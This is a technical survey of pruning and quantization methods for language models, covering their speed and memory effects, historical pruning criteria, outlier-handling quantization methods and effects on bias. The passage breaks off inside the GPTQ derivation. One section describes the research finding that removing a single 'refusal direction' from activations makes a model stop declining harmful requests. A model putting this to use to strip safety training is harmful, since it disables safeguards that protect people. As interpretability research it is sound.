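# Pruning and Quantizing Language Models: Methods and Effects on Capability, Safety and Interpretability

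## What compression changes in a language model

Pruning and quantization make a trained language model cheaper to run. Pruning removes some of the numbers that make up the model, or sets them to zero. Quantization keeps all the numbers but rounds them so that each takes fewer bits to store. Developers use both to fit a model onto a smaller machine or to serve more people from the same one, and they normally want the model's behaviour to stay the same. But that behaviour comes entirely from the numbers, so a compressed copy is strictly speaking a different model. The *original* is the uncompressed model, usually stored in 16-bit numbers. A *build* is one compressed copy of it, made with one method at one setting.

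### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, and most are decoder-only, which means they predict text from left to right. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The model uses its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, to compute activations, the intermediate results for each text. Pruning and the simplest kind of quantization change the weights, which in turn changes the activations. Some quantization methods also round the activations.

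A layer has an attention half and an MLP half (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the connection between them as the *residual stream*. For each token, this is the sum of its first vector and everything the layers so far have added. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in. The attention half consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, moving information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP half works on each token separately. Its hidden units are called *neurons*, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

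Because of the additive design, pruning can remove a layer's computation without changing the shape of the vector passed to the next layer. If a layer turns x into x + f(x), deleting f passes x along unchanged, though x may lack information the next layer needs.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, the *experts*, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). These models do little arithmetic per token for their size, but all of the experts have to be held in memory, so they are obvious candidates for compression.

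The last item is the *key-value cache*. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then blends the earlier tokens' values according to how well their keys match the query. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the software stores them in the cache, which grows with every token of input and output. To keep it small, many recent models let several query heads share one key-value head, which is called grouped-query attention.

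### Why size matters

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a billion weights take 2 GB. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model from Meta that is often used as a test case in compression research, has about 8.03 billion weights and takes 16.06 GB. At 4.5 bits per weight, it takes 8.03 × 4.5 / 8, or about 4.5 GB. The same reduction shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 GB to about 39 GB. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* that 140 GB is more than an 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold. The 39 GB version fits, with room left for the cache.

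Size also limits speed. A model first processes the whole prompt at once (*prefill*) and then generates its answer one token at a time (*decoding*). During prefill each weight serves many tokens, and the limit is often how fast the chip can multiply. During decoding for a single user, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory for every new token and, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, uses them only once before the next step, while its arithmetic units sit idle. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, writes the resulting lower limit as

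time per token ≥ (bytes of weights + bytes of cache) / memory bandwidth

For Llama-3.1-8B, the key-value cache takes 2 × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers per head × 2 bytes, or about 0.13 MB per token. A text of 16,384 tokens therefore needs 2.1 GB. The weights take up more memory than the cache until texts get long. NVIDIA's L4, a modest data-centre GPU, moves 300 GB per second, so it needs at least 54 milliseconds to read the weights at 16 bits per weight and at least 15 milliseconds at 4.5 bits.

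Real systems only sometimes get that gain. Chen timed a similar model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on an L4 GPU and found that it took 62 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 17 at about 4.25 bits, close to what the formula predicts. That result used software tuned for that generation of chip. Two other widely used 4-bit implementations took 45 and 59 milliseconds, the second barely faster than no quantization. On an H100, a much faster GPU, the uncompressed model reached only 27% of the speed that the memory bandwidth allows, because much of each step was spent launching many small operations, which takes just as long when the weights are smaller.

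### Three kinds of pruning

*Unstructured pruning* sets individual weights to zero in any position. *Semi-structured pruning* also zeroes individual weights, but in a fixed pattern, nearly always 2:4, where two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. *Structured pruning* removes whole units, such as neurons, attention heads, layers or experts.

Structured pruning is the only kind of pruning that makes a model run faster on ordinary hardware without special support. Removing a neuron deletes a row or column from a weight matrix, leaving a smaller dense matrix that standard chips and libraries handle well.

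Scattered zeros are much harder to exploit. The software must record where the surviving weights are, and when half of them survive, this record can take as much space as the weights. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that at 50% zeros, every earlier GPU program for sparse multiplication was slower than the standard dense one, which multiplies the zeros too. The paper's program is the first to beat the dense one on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, but only in decoding. It is still slower in prefill, which processes many tokens at once. Removing half the weights of a 30-billion-weight model reduced memory use by about 21%.

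The 2:4 pattern restricts where zeros can go so that hardware can skip them. NVIDIA's chips since the Ampere generation have circuits that skip the two zeros in each group of four weights, and AMD and Meta have adopted the pattern too. These circuits cover twice as many weights per cycle, so the speedup over dense multiplication cannot exceed 2×. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports speedups near that limit when many tokens are processed together, and sometimes a slowdown when few are. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight model serving a single user on an H100 produced 136 tokens per second in dense 16-bit form and 115 in 2:4 form. Dense 8-bit numbers gave 198 tokens per second, and combining them with 2:4 gave 234. The pattern can therefore help, but mainly once the model has been quantized as low as the chip supports. Few people used it, and in 2026 the maintainers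 of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, removed their 2:4 support.

A stricter pruning pattern leaves less freedom to spare the important weights. The usual measure of the damage is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a reference text. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. For a 7-billion-weight Llama model, Lu and colleagues list a perplexity of 5.47 before pruning. It rises to 7.79 after Wanda, a standard method, zeroes half the weights with no required pattern (unstructured pruning), and to 11.6 when Wanda zeroes the same number under the 2:4 rule. Perplexity also rises sharply under unstructured pruning when more weights are removed, reaching 215 at 70% zeros.

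Structured pruning, which removes whole units, does the most damage. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) compared six methods for removing half of Llama-3.1-8B this way, and the best two raised perplexity from 6.4 to between 34 and 40. The figures above are for a different model, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is too wide for the difference in models to explain.

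### Rounding to the nearest step

The simplest quantization method is *round-to-nearest*. With N bits there are 2ᴺ available codes, and the method spreads them evenly between the smallest and the largest weight in a row. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, give it in this form, where Δ is the *scale* (the distance between steps), z the *zero point* (the code that stands for zero), and q the stored code:

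Δ = (max − min) / (2ᴺ − 1)

z = round(−min / Δ)

q = clip(round(w / Δ + z), 0, 2ᴺ − 1)

"Clip" forces the result into the permitted range. To use the weight, the software computes Δ × (q − z). The *rounding error* is the difference between this value and the original weight.

Suppose the four weights −0.10, 0.35, −1.00 and 2.00 are quantized to 2 bits, which allow the codes 0 to 3. If all four share one scale, the scale is Δ = (2.00 + 1.00) / 3 = 1 and the zero point is z = 1, so the only values available are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The two small weights, −0.10 and 0.35, both round to 0, which in effect prunes them.

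If each pair has its own scale, the second pair keeps Δ = 1 and z = 1. For the first pair, Δ = (0.35 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.15 and z = round(0.67) = 1, so the available values are −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.30.

| Weight | Code, one scale | Restored | Code, two scales | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 |
| −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 2.00 | 3 | 2.00 | 3 | 2.00 |

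The sum of squared errors falls from 0.1325 to 0.005. The error was higher in the first case because the single large weight widened the quantization steps for its neighbours. Giving each group its own scale limits this problem to one group.

Scales take up space too. One 16-bit scale for every two weights would add 8 bits per weight, undoing much of the compression. In practice, groups contain between 16 and 128 weights. Four-bit codes with a 16-bit scale per 128 weights take 4 + 16/128 = 4.125 bits per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, with an 8-bit scale per 16 weights, takes 4.5, the figure used earlier.

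All this is *post-training quantization*, which rounds a trained model. *Quantization-aware training* simulates the rounding during training so the weights adapt to it. Round-to-nearest uses only the weights, but better-known post-training methods such as GPTQ and AWQ also run sample text, called *calibration data*, through the model to find out which rounding errors matter.

Rounding and pruning do different kinds of damage, and Qin compares them at equal storage. A 2:4 matrix with 8-bit values needs 4 bits per original weight for the values, 1 bit for positions and a little for scales. The total is about 5.1 bits, the same as for a dense 5-bit matrix. On random bell-curve data, the 2:4 version has a relative error of 36.4% and the dense version 5.5%. The errors are 36.4% and 11.7% at 4.1 bits, and 37.3% and 27.4% at 3.1 bits. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, but storing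 the surviving weights more precisely doesn't bring back the deleted ones. Quantization also did better on the weights of two real 8-billion-weight models at every storage size Qin tried, though the margin was small at 3 bits.

### Refusal and the refusal direction

A model trained only on raw text will continue almost any text it is given. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and, in *safety training*, to decline harmful ones. A *refusal* is a reply that declines the request. Safety training adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything else, so compressing those weights could in principle disturb the effects of that training.

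Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion weights. Researchers usually find this direction by running a few dozen harmful and a few dozen harmless requests through the model, recording the residual stream at one layer and one token position, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is the *refusal direction* r. Replacing each activation x by x − (x · r)r removes the component of x along r, and the model stops refusing harmful requests. Adding a multiple of r makes it refuse harmless ones.

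Later work suggests that a single direction can probably control refusal well but doesn't fully explain it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing the activations along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion, and the directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. Erasing the safety direction left in place 30% to 50% of the refusals that had nothing to do with safety. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, also cites evidence for a separate direction that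 marks a request as harmful, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still comply.

### Measuring what changed

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to small damage, and most compression papers report it. It is meaningful only as a comparison between a compressed model and its original on the same text. For example, uncompressed Qwen3-8B has a perplexity of 9.7 and uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B has 6.4, so the gap does not come from compression damage.

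Perplexity can also miss large differences in capability. Qin pruned Llama-3.1-8B to the 2:4 pattern and retrained it on 1 billion tokens, which brought perplexity to 8.19. Sparse-Llama, a 2:4 version of the same model retrained on 13 billion tokens, has a perplexity of 8.13. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the first solved 30% and the second 61%, compared with 60% for the original model. The test used 250 problems, with a margin of about 6 points either way, so chance does not explain the gap. *Benchmark accuracy*, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right, is the second common measure.

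Safety tests report two rates. The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that it declines, often measured on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions worded to look dangerous. Both rates are needed because a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate. In large tests, another model usually classifies which responses are refusals. Joad and colleagues used a classifier called WildGuard and compared its labels with human ones.

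## Scoring weights by the cost of removing them, 1989 to 2020

The simplest way to choose which weights to prune is *magnitude pruning*, which removes those closest to zero regardless of how sensitive the network is to each one. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) proposed ranking weights by *saliency* instead, which is how much the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rises when a weight is deleted. Deleting each weight in turn and retesting the network would take far too long, so they estimated the saliencies from the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

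### Half the curvature times the squared weight

If each weight i changes by a small amount δᵢ, a Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss E:

ΔE = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (over pairs i ≠ j) + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how fast that slope changes as the weight changes. For two different weights i and j, hᵢⱼ describes how changes to them interact. The h values form a matrix called the Hessian, H.

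Le Cun and colleagues made three approximations. Training has reached a minimum, so the slopes are zero. The interactions between weights are small enough to ignore, and so are the higher-order terms. Only the curvature term is left. Deleting a weight means changing it by −wᵢ, so its saliency is

sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

A weight of 0.5 with curvature 0.1 has a score of ½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125, while a weight of 0.1 with curvature 4 has a score of ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. The larger weight should be removed, because the loss is nearly flat in its direction. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one and raise the loss by 60% more.

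Computing the curvatures takes about as much work as computing an ordinary gradient. Le Cun and colleagues tried the method on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights, and deleting by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting by magnitude. The predicted loss matched the real one for about the first 800 deletions. After that the prediction was too low, partly because the neglected interactions between weights added up. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, and the error barely changed.

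### Adjusting the weights that remain

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the interactions back. In every network they examined, many interaction terms were about as large as the curvatures. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, sets one weight q to zero and works out how to change all the others so that the loss rises as little as possible. The best change, and the rise in the loss that remains, are

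δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and e_q is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. If there are no interactions, L_q is the same as the Optimal Brain Damage score.

Suppose the two weights in the example also have an interaction of 0.6. Deleting the 0.5 weight alone still raises the loss by 0.0125. Optimal Brain Surgeon also moves the other weight from 0.1 to 0.175, so the loss rises by only 0.00125, a tenth as much. The methods always agree on which weight to delete when there are only two, but they can disagree when there are more.

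Hassibi and Stork showed this on a nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to remove. Only the network that Optimal Brain Surgeon pruned could still compute the function, and retraining could not repair the other two. On three small logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 at the same accuracy. Hassibi and Stork noted that people could recover the logical rules behind the data from networks this small, an early suggestion that pruning might make networks easier to understand.

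They also pointed out that the same derivation works when a weight is fixed at a constant other than zero. Rounding fixes weights in this way, and GPTQ, the quantization method mentioned earlier, descends from Optimal Brain Surgeon.

### Why magnitude pruning displaced these methods

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 6.6 million entries for the digit network. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 61 million weights, it would have 3.7 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up about 15 petabytes at four bytes each. Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) were already looking for a version of Optimal Brain Surgeon that needed less computation and storage. Optimal Brain Damage avoids the full matrix but still needs each weight's curvature.

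Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, went back to scoring weights by magnitude and relied on retraining to recover the lost accuracy. They trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold, retrained the rest from their current values, and repeated the last two steps. AlexNet went from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without retraining, they could remove only about half the weights before accuracy fell. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

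Han, Mao and Dally (2015), in *Deep Compression*, added quantization. They grouped each layer's surviving weights into clusters and stored one shared value per cluster, so each weight needed only a short code for its cluster. Most of AlexNet's weights are in layers that needed only 32 shared values, or 5 bits per weight. They then trained the shared values further and applied Huffman coding, a lossless method that uses fewer bits for common codes. AlexNet shrank from 240 MB to 6.9 MB, again at the same accuracy. With pruning or quantization alone, accuracy began to fall seriously below about 8% of the original size, while the two together reached 3%.

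Hassibi and Stork had called it "simply wishful thinking" to expect retraining to make up for many wrong deletions. That was true of their nine-weight network, but AlexNet probably had enough spare weights for a poor choice to matter much less. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared pruning methods in thousands of experiments on an image classifier and a translation model, and found that magnitude pruning did as well as more complex methods or better. The more complex methods learned during training which weights to drop, so the comparison did not test Optimal Brain Surgeon. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) agrees that magnitude pruning is often very effective, but cites several works in which more precise methods did significantly better, especially when few weights remain.

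### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If a network works just as well with a tenth of its weights, training the small network from the start would take less compute, but people who tried this usually got lower accuracy. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that the weights' starting values explained the difference. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from those same starting values, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. They called such a subnetwork a *winning ticket*.

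To find a winning ticket, they trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and repeated the cycle. In a small digit classifier, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. When they gave the same connections new random starting values, the subnetwork took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the pattern of connections alone could not explain the winning ticket's success.

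Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, without testing it, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible winning tickets. Their experiments covered only small image datasets. In the deeper networks, they found winning tickets at higher learning rates only by raising the rate gradually at the start of training. The method required training a network 15 or more times, so it saved no computation. They hoped later methods could prune much earlier.

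Training an already pruned network to full accuracy has proved difficult. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) tested several ways of choosing which weights to remove before training. On one image classifier, VGG-16, the best method removed up to 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, while magnitude pruning after training removed up to 93%. Gale and colleagues repeated the lottery ticket experiments on larger tasks and could not train the pruned networks from scratch to the same accuracy. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems.

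### Attention heads with recognisable roles

In 2019 two groups pruned whole attention heads from translation models. The models were transformers with an *encoder*, which processes the source sentence, and a *decoder*, which writes the translation. Both groups measured quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) multiplied each encoder head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Nearly all the gates ended up either fully open or fully closed. In an English–Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. In a model for translating film subtitles, an easier task, closing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25.

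Before pruning, they had looked for heads with a clear role. A *positional* head attends most to the same neighbouring position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. A *syntactic* head links words in a particular grammatical relation more reliably than a guess based on word order. The best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the guess. One head in the first layer attended most to the rarest words in the sentence. Pruning removed the positional and syntactic heads last, and every role was still present with 17 heads left. With fewer, some heads took on a second role and positional heads began to track syntax, so a head's role can change when others are removed.

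Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without further training. In a larger translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a significant difference when removed one at a time, and for four of those eight, removal improved the score. When heads were removed together, quality fell sharply once more than about 20% of the translation model's heads were gone, or 40% in BERT, a model for classifying text. A head may be redundant only while other heads can replace it, an interaction that Optimal Brain Damage leaves out. Voita and colleagues removed many more heads, probably because their encoder kept training during pruning. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how steeply the loss changed with each head's gate, a type of Taylor score that later methods also use for neurons and layers.

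Later theoretical work partly supports the idea that a model needs one head per job. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studied a simplified attention model and found that, for two variants of attention, pruning could remove all but about one head per hidden feature in the data. But *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites newer evidence that a head's effect can depend on context and on the other heads, so assigning each head a fixed job is at best an approximation.

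### Losses that average accuracy conceals

All these studies judged success by an average score. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked at individual classes and images instead. They trained 30 image classifiers for each compression setting to separate the effect of compression from ordinary variation between training runs. They pruned by magnitude during training and quantized afterwards. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they tested whether the change in accuracy differed from the average change across all classes.

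| Setting | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit integers (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |

The tests used a 5% significance level, at which about 50 classes would appear affected by chance, so the result for 16-bit numbers may be just noise. The counts for pruning are far higher than 50. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. Eight-bit quantization affected far fewer classes than heavy pruning.

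Hooker and colleagues also identified the images whose most common label differed between the 30 original models and the 30 pruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test images, and the original models classified only 40% of them correctly. People who inspected a sample found that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. So some of the apparent damage fell on images with no clear right answer. Some of it was also not due to pruning, because about 2,000 images changed label even when the models used 16-bit numbers instead of being pruned, close to the roughly 2,200 that changed at 50% pruning.

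Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, applied the same approach to groups of people. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Pruning 95% of its weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rates of the two kinds of error changed unevenly:

| Error | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond, classified as blond | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
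| Blond, classified as not blond | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |

The paper emphasises that false positives rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, and links this to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training set. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because the first row covers men who are not blond. The largest rise in percentage points was in the share of blond women the model missed, and total error rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference by age is clearer among men, whose total error rose by 49% for the older group and 8% for the young. Eight-bit quantization again had much less effect, changing the usual label of about 400 images, compared with 5,057 for 95% pruning.

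By 2020, researchers widely believed that large networks had far more weights than they needed for good average accuracy. Hooker and colleagues suggested that many of these seemingly unnecessary weights help with rare and unusual examples, which hardly affect an average. Similarly, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that a language model's overall bias score can miss items on which the model becomes biased only after compression, and recommends comparing the original and compressed models item by item.

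## Rounding large models without retraining, 2022 to 2024

Han and colleagues retrained AlexNet after compressing it. Few people can retrain a language model with many billions of weights, so from 2022 much of the research went into post-training quantization, which takes minutes or hours on a single GPU. Rounding weights to 8 bits was fairly easy, but rounding activations was much harder. Developers wanted to round both because a GPU can use its fast 8-bit integer arithmetic only when the weights and activations are both 8-bit integers. Rounding only the weights saves memory and speeds up decoding, but the software has to convert them back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying.

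### A few very large activations

Each position in an activation vector is a *channel*. Every token has a value in every channel, and each channel has its own weights in the next matrix. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that a handful of channels in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than the rest. These *activation outliers* appear in the same channels for most tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a single text produced about 150,000 outliers, all in six channels. Smaller models had outliers in only some layers, but models with about 6.7 billion weights or more had them in every layer.

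The model depends heavily on these channels. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, although the channels held only about 0.1% of the values. Zeroing the same number of random channels raised perplexity by about 0.1%. A quantization method therefore can't just cut off the outliers.

Keeping the very large values makes the rounding of all the others much less precise, because the largest value sets the distance between steps. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found channels with values above 70 in OPT-13B, an open model from Meta. With 8-bit codes from −127 to 127, a largest value of 70 makes each step 70 / 127 ≈ 0.55. An ordinary channel with values between −0.7 and 0.7 can then use only the codes −1, 0 and 1.

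Giving each channel its own scale would solve the problem. In a simulation by Xiao and colleagues, OPT-66B averaged 69.5% accuracy at 16 bits, 32.9% with one activation scale per token, and 69.4% with one per channel. But GPUs can't use per-channel scales efficiently, because a matrix multiplication adds up products across channels. If the products share a scale, the GPU can add them as integers and apply the scale once at the end. With a different scale for each channel, it has to rescale every product before adding it, which loses the speed of integer arithmetic.

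### Keeping the outliers in 16 bits, or shrinking them

LLM.int8() uses 16 bits to multiply the channels that contain any value above 6 and 8 bits to multiply the rest, then adds the two results. Models of up to 13 billion weights had at most seven such channels, so keeping them in 16 bits takes only about 0.1% more memory. For a 13-billion-weight model, Dettmers and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.45 both before quantization and with LLM.int8(), compared with 16.48 when the same 8-bit rounding was applied to every channel.

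The weakness of LLM.int8() is speed. Dettmers and colleagues reported that it roughly doubled the speed of the very large multiplications in a 175-billion-weight model but slowed small models. Xiao and colleagues found that OPT-13B took 153 milliseconds to process a batch of four 256-token texts at 16 bits and 237 milliseconds with LLM.int8().

SmoothQuant shrinks the outliers before rounding. It divides each activation channel j by a number sⱼ and multiplies the weights that meet that channel by the same number, so the output stays the same:

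Y = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W)

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

X holds the activations and W the weights, and α sets how much of the difficulty of rounding moves from the activations to the weights. Suppose an outlier channel reaches 64, ordinary channels reach 1, and the weights reach 1 everywhere. With α = 0.5, the outlier channel has s = √64 / √1 = 8 and the ordinary channels have s = 1. The largest activation falls to 8, and the weights for that channel grow to 8. An ordinary activation channel now has 33 usable codes instead of 5. In most places the division adds no work at run time, because the developer can build it into the weights of the preceding layer.

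OPT-175B kept its accuracy only when α was between 0.4 and 0.6, while Llama models needed 0.8 or more. With a suitable α, OPT-175B averaged 66.8% accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, compared with 66.9% for the original model and 35.5% for plain 8-bit rounding. SmoothQuant also cut the number of GPUs that OPT-175B needed from eight to four, at about the same speed. OPT-13B and OPT-30B, each on a single GPU, ran up to 1.56 times as fast as at 16 bits.

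### Scaling up the weights that meet large activations

Activations also matter when only the weights are rounded, because each weight's rounding error is multiplied by an activation. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ* (activation-aware weight quantization), tested this by rounding OPT-6.7B to 3 bits while keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits. The original model had a perplexity of 10.86, and rounding everything raised it to 23.54. Keeping the channels with the largest weights at 16 bits barely helped, lowering perplexity to 22.37, and keeping random channels did not help. Keeping the channels with the largest activations lowered it to 11.39. Weight magnitude, the standard pruning score of the previous decade, was therefore a poor guide to which weights need precision.

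Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling. It multiplies their weights by s before rounding and divides the activations by s. If the step size is Δ, the output error for one weight is about

Δ × (rounding error in steps) × x / s

Doubling one weight usually doesn't change the largest weight in its group, so the step size Δ stays the same. Halving the matching activation then halves the rounding error on average. For example, with a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3. If the weight is doubled to 0.68, it rounds to 0.7, and halving the activation makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.35.

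On OPT-6.7B, doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Multiplying them by 4 was slightly worse, at 12.36, because the scaled weights more often became the largest in their group and widened the rounding steps for their neighbours. To balance the two effects, AWQ sets each channel's multiplier to its average activation raised to a power between 0 and 1. It tries 20 powers for each layer and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least.

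Both SmoothQuant and AWQ multiply weights by a number and divide activations by it. SmoothQuant does this to make the activations smaller, even though the weights get larger, whereas AWQ does it to make the weights larger and keeps the activations at 16 bits.

### Rotating the outliers away

*DFRot* (2024) notes that scaling moves outliers from the activations to the weights rather than removing them. Eight bits provide enough codes to tolerate this, but four do not. In the SmoothQuant example, the outlier channel still reached 8 after scaling, so a 4-bit step would be 8 / 7 = 1.14 and the ordinary channels would again use only three codes.

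Rotation methods spread each outlier over all the channels. They multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix Q and the weights by its transpose, which cancel:

(XQ)(QᵀW) = XW

A rotation can spread an outlier across many channels without changing the vector's length. The usual choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1/√n or −1/√n for n channels. With four channels, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into four values of magnitude 4. With 4,096 channels, each channel receives 1/64 of the outlier's magnitude. QuIP, an earlier method, had already rotated weights.

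*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to weights, activations and the key-value cache together. It rotates the whole residual stream by changing the weights in advance, which adds no work at run time. Transformers divide each vector by a measure of its length before each half-layer, and this still works because rotation doesn't change the length. The rotation does change the stream's coordinates, so a refusal direction r from the original model has to be replaced with rQ. The MLP contains a nonlinear function that a rotation cannot pass through, so the model performs an extra rotation during inference just before the *down projection*, the matrix that writes the MLP's result back to the stream. Keys and queries also need an extra rotation. A fast algorithm for Hadamard matrices keeps the added computation small.

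With everything at 4 bits, Llama-2-70B kept 99% of its accuracy on standard benchmarks, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47. Prefill ran up to 3.33 times as fast. At 6 and 8 bits, Ashkboos and colleagues found no loss even with plain rounding and no calibration data.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, used *kurtosis* to measure how well rotation removes outliers. Kurtosis is about 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. Many layers of Llama-2-7B had a kurtosis above 200 before rotation and about 3 after it. But when the researchers rounded weights and activations to 4 bits after each of 100 random rotations, the best model was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst. Random Hadamard matrices were usually better, but their accuracy still varied by up to 6 points.

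SpinQuant therefore trains the rotation, Q, while leaving the model's weights fixed. It adjusts Q to lower the rounded model's loss on 800 text samples, using an update rule that keeps Q orthogonal. Training took about 30 minutes for Llama-3-8B. With 4-bit weights, activations and cache, Llama-2-7B reached an average accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 66.9% for the original model. SmoothQuant scored 25 points lower than SpinQuant at the same setting.

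### GPTQ: using later weights to correct earlier errors

QuaRot and SpinQuant both normally use GPTQ to round the rotated weights. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, had introduced it as a method for weights alone. Round-to-nearest makes the error in each weight as small as possible, but what affects the model is the error in a layer's output, where the errors of different weights can add up or cancel. GPTQ therefore looks for the rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

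‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is a layer's original weight matrix and X the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads the calibration data. Each row of W computes one output, so GPTQ can treat the rows separately. If rounding changes a row by δ, the squared error in its output is

δ H δᵀ, with H = XXᵀ

The diagonal of H contains each channel's total squared activation, and the other entries measure how strongly pairs of channels are active together. (Frantar and colleagues define H as 2XXᵀ, but the 2 cancels in the update.)

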